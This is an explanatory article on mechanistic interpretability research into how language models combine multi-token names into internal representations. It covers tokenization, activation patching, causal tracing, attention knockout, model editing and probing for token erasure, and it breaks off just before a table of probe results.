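# How language models represent names and phrases that span several tokens

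## Tokens, names and activations

A language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Many names and terms, such as "Neil Young", "black hole" and "northeastern", span several tokens, which enter the model separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, want to know whether the model combines these tokens into one internal representation of the person, place or term, or keeps them separate and uses each one when a prediction requires it.

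### How a tokenizer cuts text

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Developers usually build its vocabulary by byte-pair encoding. They start with single bytes or characters, find the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, add the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeat until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words become single tokens, while rarer ones stay in pieces. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and its successor Llama-3-8B has about 128,000. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token.

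Because the merges follow frequency, the tokenizer often splits words in places that make no sense to a reader. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives several examples from Llama-2-7B. "Patrolling" becomes pat + rolling. "Northeastern" becomes n + ort + he + astern, with neither "north" nor "east" among the pieces. "Hawaii" becomes two tokens when capitalized (Hawai + i) and four when lowercase (ha + w + ai + i).

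Whether a concept takes several tokens depends on the tokenizer as well as on the concept. Standard tokenizers cut text at word boundaries before merging anything, so "black hole" always takes at least two tokens. SuperBPE, a newer variant, also merges across those boundaries, so a frequent phrase can become a single token. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) compares SuperBPE with other tokenizers. Researchers can also override the tokenizer by hand. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) compares what a model computes when it receives "table" as its usual single token and when it receives the word as ta + ble. This paper and others use the term "detokenization" for the assembly of pieces into one representation.

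Even when every token in a phrase is a real word, the meaning of the phrase may not follow from the meanings of the words. Nobody could work out from "break", "a" and "leg" that the phrase wishes an actor luck, or from "Neil" and "Young" separately that the name refers to a particular singer. Feucht and colleagues call such sequences lexical items because they function as single units of meaning, and argue that a model must store their meanings somewhere because it cannot derive them. By contrast, a model could handle "red car" by keeping "red" and "car" separate, so idioms, names and arbitrarily split words are more informative cases.

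### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers called the token's embedding. In Llama-2-7B the list has 4,096 entries. A stack of layers, 32 in that model, then updates the vector at every token position. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation, and the running vector at one position, followed from the bottom of the stack to the top, is the residual stream. Each layer adds two contributions to it:

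new activation = old activation + attention output + MLP output

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the activation at any layer is the original embedding plus every vector the layers have added up to that point. A later layer can add a vector that cancels part of an earlier one, so early information can fade.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. At every position, a head assigns weights that add up to one to that position and the ones before it, and writes a weighted mixture of information from those positions into the residual stream. The same MLP (multi-layer perceptron) runs separately at every position, using only the activation at that position as input. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result and multiplies by a second matrix.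 To combine "New" with "Orleans", the model has to use attention to move information from the position of "New" to that of "Orleans", where the MLP can then process the two together.

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final activation into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. The model makes a prediction at every position, but when it generates text, only the prediction at the last position is used to choose the next token. That token is added to the text, and the model runs again.

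### Why the last token of a name matters

Attention in these models lets a position receive information only from itself and earlier positions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, illustrate this with the prompt "New Orleans is in", where "Orleans" receives information from "New" but not the reverse. At "New", the next word could still be "York" or "Zealand". Feucht and colleagues make the same point about the Space Needle, Seattle's observation tower. At "Space", the model cannot yet bring in facts about Seattle, since the next word might be "Jam" or "Station".

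The last token of a name is therefore the first position where the activation can depend on the whole name, and most studies examine that position. Before the first layer, the activation at "Needle" is only the embedding of "Needle", so attention must bring in information from the earlier tokens before the activation can represent the whole name. Kaplan and colleagues describe this process for "unhappiness" in *From Tokens to Words* (2024). The tokenizer splits the word into un + h + appiness, attention carries information from the first two tokens to the position of the third, and the MLP layers there retrieve a representation of the full word.

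A model can sometimes represent a name before reading its last token. Feucht and colleagues note that a model that has read "The", "E" and "iff" may already represent the Eiffel Tower, because hardly anything else begins that way. The name can also be represented at later positions, since they can all read from the last token. In "New Orleans is in", for example, the model predicts "Louisiana" from the activation at "in", so any information it uses about the city must reach that position.

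But the architecture does not force the model to build the name at its last token. The position of "in" can read from "New" and "Orleans" separately, and a later MLP could combine them there. The experiments have to rule out this alternative.

### Reading an activation and intervening on it

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) divides the methods into two groups. Observational methods read an activation without changing the model's run. They include probes, which are small classifiers or regressions trained to predict a chosen fact from activations; lenses, which translate an activation into a ranked list of words; and sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into recognisable features. Interventional methods change an activation during a run and measure the effect on the output.

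A successful reading shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. Barez and colleagues list ways an accurate probe can mislead. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have detected something that merely correlates with its target, as a word's frequency does with its part of speech.

Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied an image transformer that counts shapes on a grid. In its final layers, probes read the total count from the image patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping those activations for ones from another image did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count only weakly, but copying one shape's activation from a two-shape image into a one-shape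 image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The study used one small model and 20 pairs of artificial images, so it gives little indication of how often the same thing happens in language models. It does show that probing and intervention can't substitute for each other as evidence.

The swap that Huang and Chang used is activation patching, the most common intervention in work on names. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts and three runs of the model:

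1. Run the source prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. The model predicts "Paris".
2. Run the target prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The model predicts "Rome".
3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved one from the source run. The layers above then compute as usual.

If the output shifts towards "Paris", the copied activation contained enough of the information that differs between the two runs to cause the shift. Many papers call the source run "clean" and the target run "corrupted".

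To compare patches, researchers usually report the share of the gap that a patch closes:

share closed = (patched − target baseline) / (source baseline − target baseline)

All the terms are the same measurement taken in different runs. As an invented example, suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.90 in the source run, 0.10 in the target run and 0.70 after the patch. The patch has closed (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.75, or 75% of the gap. A result of 0% would mean the patch had no effect, and 100% would mean a full match with the source run. In Busigin and Pinter's main experiment, the measurement is a similarity score for how well the model has rebuilt a word from its pieces, with baselines of about 0.95 (source) and 0.43 (target). A patch that closes 53% of that gap leaves the score at roughly 0.71.

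The share can exceed 100% or fall below 0%. In the invented example, a patched probability of 0.95 would give 106%, and one of 0.06 would give −5%. Barez and colleagues also warn about a denominator close to zero. With baselines of 0.12 and 0.10, for example, a rise of 0.03 counts as 150%.

Zhang and Nanda, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), found that activation patching results are sensitive to methodological details, including the choice of measurement. Heimersheim and Nanda, in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), advise against relying on probabilities alone, because these exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference from 0 to 2 takes the probability of the favoured answer from 50% to 88%, while raising it from 4 to 6 takes it only from 98.2% to 99.8%.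 They prefer to measure the logit difference, which records both changes as an increase of 2.

They also distinguish two directions of patching. Copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on the original. These tests can give different results. For example, if a model holds "Eiffel Tower" at two positions and either is enough to produce "Paris", restoring one in a corrupted run brings the answer back, but corrupting only one in a clean run doesn't change it.

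A successful patch may not show which information it transferred. In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, copying the layer-20 activation at "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt changed the output from "Rome" to "Paris". A lens applied to the same activation ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. The patch may have transferred information that identifies the tower, or only its location. Asking about the tower's height or builder after the same patch would help distinguish these two possibilities.

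### Four tests of a unit

Saying that a model holds a name as one unit means that the name can be read from a single position, that the representation is specific to the whole name, that the model uses it, and that it stays the same across contexts and wordings. These four tests apply to the evidence from every method, and a name can pass each of them to varying degrees.

For "black hole", reading from a single position means recovering the astronomical object from the activation at "hole" without using the activation at "black". If a method needs both activations, the model may only be storing the two words separately. Even when one position is enough, a probe that places the Space Needle in Seattle may be relying on the token "Needle" alone. Its success is therefore weak evidence that the activation represents the whole name, unless it is compared with how well the last token by itself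 predicts the location.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, point out that "black hole" and "black coffee" share a token, so finding "black" in an activation does not show which of them the model represents. Finding both words is not enough either. If the vector for "black" were (1, 0) and the vector for "hole" were (0, 1), their sum would be (1, 1) for both "black hole" and "hole black". A representation of the whole phrase has to differ from those of other phrases with the same words, and it should contain something that the parts do not supply.

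Interventions can test whether a model uses its representation of a name. If it does, replacing that representation with another name's should change the model's answers to fit the other name. Unrelated answers should stay the same, since a patch that disrupts everything will disrupt answers about the name too. Barez and colleagues measure this selectivity as the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours.

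Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be identified in different contexts, so its representation should be stable. The representation of "bank" in the financial sense should be much the same in a news report and in a novel, and different from that of a river bank. "Hawaii" and "hawaii" should likewise have similar representations even though their tokens differ. Attempts to read concepts from a model's activations often lack this stability. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that other researchers built to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true. The probes did well on plain statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth in the original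 sentences but no longer did once the wording changed.

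## Corrupting, restoring and blocking a name in a factual question

Research on where a model handles names grew out of work on how it recalls facts. In 2021 a group led by Mor Geva proposed that MLPs work like a lookup table, in which the first matrix detects a pattern and the second outputs something associated with it. Their proposal left open which layers and positions a model relies on when it completes a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for these layers and positions in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They adapted causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Other researchers had used it in 2020 to study gender bias in language models.

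### Corrupting a name and restoring one activation

Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching in which the corrupted prompt is the original prompt with noise on the name:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers save the activation at every layer and position.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the name's tokens. The noise has three times the spread of the model's ordinary embeddings. The rest of the prompt stays intact, so the model still receives the question but has lost much of the information about its subject.
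3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one position.

They repeat the third step for every layer and position, which produces a grid of effects:

total effect = clean probability − corrupted probability

indirect effect = restored probability − corrupted probability

Dividing the probability regained by restoring an activation by the probability lost to corruption gives the share of the gap that the restored activation closes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a trace for "The Space Needle is in the city of", where the name is split into the tokens Space + Need + le. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the model's prediction of the answer depends almost entirely on the tokens with noise added.

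Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points before rounding. The largest average effects were:

| What the researchers restored | Position | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| One activation, at layer 15 | Last token of the name | 8.7 points |
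| MLP outputs from ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the name | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs from ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the name | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs from ten neighbouring layers | Last token of the prompt | about 8 points |

Restoring a single activation at the name's last token therefore closed about 47% of the gap. The best layer differs between facts, and choosing it separately for each fact raised the share to about 60%. The grid also had a second peak, in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which was expected because restoring the last activation recovers the answer by construction. The peak at the name, well before the model answers, was the new finding.

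Restoring the MLP or attention output of one layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time. The 6.6 points for MLPs are therefore not a fraction of the 8.7 points from restoring a single activation. MLPs and attention can still be compared with each other, and at the name's last token, restoring MLP outputs had about four times the effect of restoring attention outputs.

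To test the role of the MLPs more directly, Meng and colleagues restored a clean activation at the name's last token but froze the MLP outputs at that position in their corrupted state. Activations from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead produced no such change. Low-layer activations seem to carry information that identifies the name, which the middle-layer MLPs turn into information about the answer. Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs recall properties of the subject and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

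The peak at the name's last token also appeared in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion. When the researchers added noise to the token after the name as well as to the name itself, the effects shrank somewhat but stayed concentrated at the name's last token.

### What a restored activation proves

The noise stays on "Space" and "Need", and only the activation at "le" is restored to its clean value. If the model then answers "Seattle" again, that activation must carry much of the information needed for the answer, including whatever is needed from the earlier tokens. This is good evidence that information about a name gathers at its last token.

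Recovering "Seattle" by restoring the activation at "le" doesn't show that the name has become one indivisible unit. Attention could have copied "Space" and "Need" to that position and left all three pieces side by side in the residual stream. Restoring the activation would still bring "Seattle" back, because the MLPs in later layers could combine the pieces. A trace for a single question also can't show whether the activation identifies the landmark or only its location, which was also unclear from the Eiffel Tower patch.

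For some names, earlier tokens matter more than the last one. When GPT-2 XL names the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive activation is at "Windows", and neither "Media" nor "Player" matters much. Its answer that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo does not depend on "Electric". The model relies mainly on "Madame" to answer where Madame de Montesson died. But for NTFS, a Microsoft file system whose name the tokenizer splits up, the last letter is decisive.

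These exceptions make sense if the model uses whichever part of the name is enough for the question. "Windows" already suggests Microsoft, so the model can answer without combining the tokens of "Windows Media Player". The traces therefore depend on both the fact and the name, and a question about what the program does might produce a peak at "Player". To test whether a model combines a name's tokens, researchers need questions that it can't answer from any single token.

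### Blocking the route from the name to the answer

Causal tracing locates information but does not track how it moves between token positions. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) designed attention knockout to track this movement in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models correctly complete with "Apple".

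An attention head turns scores into weights with the softmax function. If researchers set the score between two positions to minus infinity, the weight becomes zero and no information passes directly between them at that layer. Geva and colleagues blocked the final position of the prompt from attending to the name, in windows of nine layers for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J. They blocked several layers together because information blocked at one layer might otherwise pass through another.

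Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the question, reduced it by 35–45%, in earlier layers. The final position therefore receives information about the question first and then about the subject. Part of the 60% drop is unrelated to names, because these models depend heavily on the first position in a prompt, whatever token is there. When the researchers left that position unblocked, the drop was at most 40%.

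Knockout can also test whether a model leaves "New" and "Orleans" separate and reads each one from a later position, the alternative raised in the previous section. In GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues blocked the final position from reading all but one token of the name. The prediction usually remained intact when the remaining token was the last one in the name, but the probability of the answer typically fell by 50–100% when it was an earlier one. The final position therefore rarely needs to read the earlier tokens of a name directly.

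This is stronger evidence for assembly at the last token than tracing alone provides, because it blocks the most obvious competing route. Information could still reach the final position in layers outside the window, or through a word in between, such as "owned", which can read the whole name. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage.

### How the last token fills with facts

The same study looked at what the activation at the last token contains. The researchers multiplied it by the unembedding, as if the model were about to make a prediction there, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then measured the share of these tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, after removing common words, and called it the attributes rate.

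The rate at the last token rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at the first token of the name or the position after it. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark". GPT-J's tokens for "Joe Montana" included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". These lists are informative because they don't follow from the separate words, since "Montana" alone suggests a US state and neither "Iron" nor "Man" suggests Ultron. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the list in GPT-2 XL contains general items such as "Jr", "Sr" and "senior" at layer 25, and "hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers" by layer 35.

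As a baseline, the researchers averaged the embeddings of a name's tokens, which gave an attributes rate of 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J. Even the best single embedding in each name averaged 19.3% and 28.6%, so most of the related words come from processing inside the model. The measure counts any word from the subject's Wikipedia paragraphs, and "hockey" would count for hundreds of players. A high rate can therefore mean that the model has identified the kind of person rather than the individual.

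To find out where the extra information comes from, Geva and colleagues set the MLP outputs at the name's last token to zero for ten layers in a row. In the early layers of GPT-2 XL, this cut the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. They conclude that early MLPs add many facts about the subject before the model selects the one it needs, a process they call subject enrichment. Attention may still be necessary, since layers outside the ten could bring in the name's earlier tokens.

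Newer models don't all follow this pattern. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares several model families and finds that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the name's last token. The depth also varies. *Moir* (2026) reports that causal tracing at the last token peaks at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, much earlier than the layer-15 peak in GPT-2 XL. So the claim that middle-layer MLPs recall facts fits some models better than others, while the importance of the last token has held up across more of them.

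After enrichment, the model has to pick out one fact. Geva and colleagues converted the vector that attention adds at the end of the prompt into tokens and checked whether the top token was the model's eventual answer. It was in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs. At the name itself, the answer's average rank was about 1,000, so attention was selecting it rather than copying the top token.

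Blocking the final position from reading the name reduced the attention figure from 68.2% to 30.2%. Blocking only the name's last token reduced it to 37.7%, which accounts for about four-fifths of the drop.

But attention heads don't always need the whole name. In 30.2% of the successful cases in GPT-2 XL, the researchers found a head whose weights link a token in the name directly to the answer. One head connects "iPod", from "iPod Classic", to "Apple". Another connects "van", from the name of the theologian Philippus van Limborch, to "Amsterdam". These links are approximate because they come from the tokens' embeddings, while heads in a running model receive activations that earlier layers have changed. Still, they suggest that a model can use a shortcut from one token alongside a richer representation of the name. A correct answer about van Limborch might depend as much on the Dutch-sounding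 token as on stored information about him.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues used their traces to justify an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), that changes a single fact in the model's weights. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME alters the second matrix of one MLP, W. It treats the MLP's internal activation at the name's last token as a key, k, and finds an output vector, v, that leads the model to answer "Paris". It then makes this change:

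new W = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v, so the name now retrieves the new fact. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits the damage to other facts. To calculate k, the researchers place the name after 50 short random texts and average the resulting activations, so ROME relies on the name producing a similar activation in different contexts. On one standard benchmark, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer for 99.8% of the edited statements.

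That success seemed to confirm the tracing results, since the edit went to a layer where tracing had located the fact. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect is strongest. Hase and colleagues tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They edited each fact at nine layers and compared the edit's success with the tracing effect at the same layer.

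The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Part of the reason may be that ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same with other editing methods, with GPT-2 XL and with scores for how well an edit carried over to paraphrases.

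They then changed the editing task to make it more like tracing. In the closest version, they kept the noise on the name and edited the model to produce the correct answer anyway. Tracing did predict success here, but it explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of edited layer alone. They suggest this is because many layers could hold a given fact, so an edit at one layer can override what the model accumulates at others.

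Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example in *KnowledgeDebugger* that fits this explanation. They edited GPT-2 XL so that it completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "Germany". In the original model, tokens related to South Africa first reached the top ten at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24, so the edit changed the answer without reproducing the way the model had originally reached it.

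Benz and colleagues also found that the traced layer changes with the wording of the prompt. For the Eiffel Tower's location, three phrasings gave layers 12, 16 and 20. For the Space Needle, two phrasings gave layers 18 and 14, although "Seattle" was among the ten highest-scoring tokens as early as layers 3 and 2, respectively. The prompts were few and hand-picked, but they illustrate why a layer number from one trace is a poor description of where a model stores a fact.

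Whether tracing and editing agree may also depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The correlation across layers between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in one of these models, LLaDA, and 0.33 in another, Dream. The LLaDA result does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares whole layers, while they asked whether tracing could predict the best place to edit a particular fact.

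The objection undermines the step from "this activation carries the fact" to "these weights store it", but not the first claim, so it matters less for how models represent names. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of the name's last token, and they note that ROME works better on average when it targets that token than when it targets another. But researchers can't treat a successful edit as independent proof that a trace found the right layer.

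### Information that is present but not used

In a prompt about one landmark, any information about a name almost certainly concerns that landmark. Longer texts mention several people, and a later position can contain information about more than one of them. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) studies this in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters, and trained probes to recover each character's personality trait from the model's activations at the full stops in the descriptions. A single set of probe weights reached 29.7% accuracy across all characters and positions, and allowing two sets raised it to 47.0%. One set specialised in the character being described, and the other in the character just before. They call these two formats the current-entity slot and the prior-entity slot. The two sets of weights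 were almost uncorrelated (0.11), so the model represents "this character is brave" and "the previous character was brave" in largely different directions.

The researchers then used patching to see which slot the model relies on. Their lists looked like "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." They replaced the activations in Alice's sentence to change the current-entity information about her. They changed the prior-entity information about her by replacing the activations in Bob's sentence with activations from a prompt where Alice had a different trait.

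When the model was asked whether anyone in the list was tall, patching Alice's sentence changed its answer, while patching Bob's had almost no effect. The same happened when it was asked to name the tall character. The probes could read Alice's trait from Bob's sentence, but the model did not use that information to answer. It did use the prior-entity slot for questions about order. Patching the sentences that followed two swapped characters changed how it answered "Who came after Alice?"

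A probe that recovers a name from a later position may therefore have found a copy that the model doesn't use for most purposes. The experiment provides little evidence about how the model combines the tokens of a name, since Bogdan and Lindsey used only one-token names in their patching lists. They also replaced whole sentences, so the results don't show which position within "Alice is tall." holds the link between Alice and her height.

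### Replacing a name with one of a different length

A researcher can replace one name with another position by position if both have the same number of tokens. If one has three tokens and the other has two, the researcher has to choose how to match their positions, and that choice affects what the patch can show.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, save the activations at all of a name's tokens and copy as many as fit onto the name being replaced, aligning the two names at their last tokens. If a two-token name replaces a three-token one, the old name's first token keeps its own activation, and in the reverse case the new name's first activation is lost. This choice makes sense if the last token carries most of the information, but whether it does is part of what a study of names would need to find out.

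The researchers gave models a new order for the days of the week, such as one that begins with Wednesday and then Monday, and asked which day came after a given one. They then replaced the activation of the day in the question with that of another day. In Gemma-31B, a Google model, the answer changed in every case to the day that followed the replacement day in the new order. A random vector of the same length produced that answer 14% of the time, which is chance for seven days. The other day's activation must therefore have transferred something specific to that day, not merely disrupted the model.

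The model also applied the order in the prompt to the replacement, giving the day that came next in either the invented order or the normal calendar, again at 1.00. The activation carried the identity of the day, and the model worked out the answer from the context. This meets the test of use from the previous section more fully than a restored "Seattle" does, because the same replacement produces different, correct answers under different rules. The result was less clean in smaller models. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma followed the replacement at 0.90 under the invented order but never under the normal one.

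It's unclear how well the alignment works for long names, because David and Fomin ran these patches only on weekdays and months, common words that tokenizers often keep whole. A score of 1.00 on those words doesn't mean the alignment would work equally well for a name like "Philippus van Limborch".

Another solution is to average a noun's activations into one vector and write it over every token of the noun being replaced. Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026) do this in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*. In one example, they save the activation of "bagel" and write it over "cherry" in "The color of a cherry is". If the score for "brown" rises, the activation carries information about bagels. They repeated this at every layer of six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and located each concept at the average of the five layers with the largest effects, weighted by effect size.

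Specific concepts, such as a kind of dish, usually had their effect at earlier layers than the broader categories above them. This was true in 61–78% of comparisons for most combinations of model and subject area. Trees fell well outside this range, at 22% in Llama-2-7B and 89% in Gemma-2-9B. Almeida and colleagues describe the specific concepts as being stored in earlier layers, but their method measures which layers most affect the answer when patched. The editing dispute shows that these can differ from the layers whose weights store the information.

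Some of their prompts also make the source of the effect hard to identify. In one, the activation at "turmeric" comes from the sentence "A yellow spice from a root is called turmeric", and the test is whether the patched model answers "yellow". That activation could have picked up the colour from earlier in the sentence rather than from the model's knowledge of the spice. Averaging causes a separate problem for research on names, because it mixes partial representations from a noun's earlier tokens with a complete one from its last. The mean can move a concept between prompts, but it doesn't show at which position the parts were combined.

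## Probing the last token of a name

Training a linear probe on the activation at a single position avoids the problem with averaging a name's activations. By probing the last token of a name, researchers have found that the name's separate tokens become harder to read from the activation as it passes through the early layers, while facts about the person or place become easier to read.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

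A linear probe multiplies an activation h by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant vector b:

prediction = Wh + b

Researchers run the language model on many examples, save the activations and adjust W and b until the predictions fit the known labels. The language model does not change. They then score the probe on examples left out of its training.

If the label is a category, such as the identity of the preceding token, the probe gives each category a score, and accuracy is the share of examples in which the correct one ranks first. If the label is a number, such as a latitude, researchers often use ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise

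Σ(true value − prediction)² + λ Σ(weight)²

The second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the training examples. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(true value − prediction)² / Σ(true value − mean)²

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, one that always guesses the mean has an R² of 0, and one that does worse than that has a negative R².

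Researchers prefer linear probes because a more powerful probe could compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activation. But a linear probe that predicts tokens in Llama-2-7B has about 131 million weights (32,000 tokens × 4,096 entries), enough to memorise a lot of its training data.

### The separate tokens become harder to read

If the activation at "Wars" in "Star Wars" contained a copy of "Star", a probe should be able to detect it. Feucht and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each layer, they trained five probes to predict the current token, each of the three tokens before it, and the next token. They trained the probes on 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of documents.

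Feucht and colleagues first tested the probes on the subjects of factual prompts, keeping only prompts that the model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama-2 and 5,495 for Llama-3). At the subject's last token, accuracy fell sharply in the early layers for both the preceding tokens and the current token, so even "Wars" became hard to read at its own position. They call this change token erasure, and their project page places it at around layer 10.

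The same pattern appeared at the last tokens of multi-token words from Wikipedia (80,606 words in Llama-2 and 91,935 in Llama-3). It also appeared for 36,723 named entities in the same articles, so the short, uniform wording of the factual prompts can't be the cause.

Probe accuracy did not drop this way elsewhere in the factual prompts, and across ordinary text it declined gradually through the layers. The drop was smaller or absent at the first and middle tokens of a subject (the paper describes it both ways). When the subject was a single token, the probes recovered the token before it almost 100% of the time. Erasure therefore depends on the model having reached the end of a sequence of tokens that belong together, not just on the position holding a subject.

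A shortage of names in the training text would not by itself explain why the probes failed on subjects in particular. Feucht and colleagues counted how often the test sequences occurred in that text, and the median was zero for both subjects and other sequences.

Erasure is evidence against one explanation of the patching results, that attention copies "Star" to the position of "Wars" and the model stores the two tokens separately there. A linear probe could read "Star" from such a copy in any name, including names absent from its training data. If the model instead replaces the two tokens with a vector for the film series, a probe can't recover "Star" unless it was trained on that name.

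### Scoring phrases by how much they erase

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for any sequence of n tokens. For each prediction they calculate a drop, which is the probability the probe gives to the correct token at layer 1 minus the probability at layer 9. They then combine the drops:

erasure score = (drop for the last token at its own position + Σ ± drop for earlier tokens) / (2n + 1)

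The sum covers the two tokens before each position in the sequence. A drop counts as positive if the earlier token belongs to the sequence and negative if it doesn't.

Their example of a likely unit is "Calgary", which Llama-2 receives as Cal + g + ary. Suppose it appears in "go to Calgary" with these invented probabilities:

| Position | Token to predict | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
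| ary | ary | 0.90 | 0.10 | +0.80 |
| ary | g | 0.90 | 0.20 | +0.70 |
| ary | Cal | 0.70 | 0.10 | +0.60 |
| g | Cal | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| g | to | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Cal | to | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |
| Cal | go | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 2.20, and dividing by 7 gives the complete name a score of 0.31. The fragment g + ary scores only 0.50 / 5 = 0.10, because the drops for "Cal" count against it.

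A model's implicit vocabulary is the set of sequences it treats as units although the tokenizer splits them. To list it, the researchers scored every possible sequence in a document. They accepted sequences from the highest score down, skipping any that overlapped with one already accepted, until they had covered the text. They kept the multi-token sequences that appeared more than once.

This produced 1,808 sequences for Llama-2 from 500 Wikipedia articles. Of these, 30.6% were multi-token words and 14.3% were named entities, including "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic". But the list contained only 1.6% of the articles' multi-token words and 1.6% of their entities. Llama-3 yielded 892 sequences from the same articles, and only about 5% were words or entities.

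Many of the other entries look odd. Lists from the Pile include a row of 72 equals signs, "these motivational" and "liquid cry", presumably a fragment of "liquid crystal". Llama-3's lists contain longer phrases, such as "by per capita income" and "thank you for your understanding", and pieces of code. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this is because Llama-3, with its larger vocabulary, splits fewer words into several tokens. Nobody has a reference list of the units a model uses, so a strange entry could be a real unit or a mistake by the method.

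Another reason for caution is that the formula does not measure erasure alone. Drops inside a two-token sequence can contribute at most 0.40 to the score, yet "storm", split into two tokens, scored 0.716. The rest must come from tokens before the sequence, which raise the score if they become easier to read between layers 1 and 9. The average across tens of thousands of words is much better evidence than any single entry in the list.

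### Places and dates become easier to read

At the same position, probes can recover facts that the tokens don't state. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran names through Llama-2 models of three sizes, saved the activation at each name's last token and trained ridge regression probes to predict a location or date. The table gives R² on names left out of training, at 60% of the model's depth:

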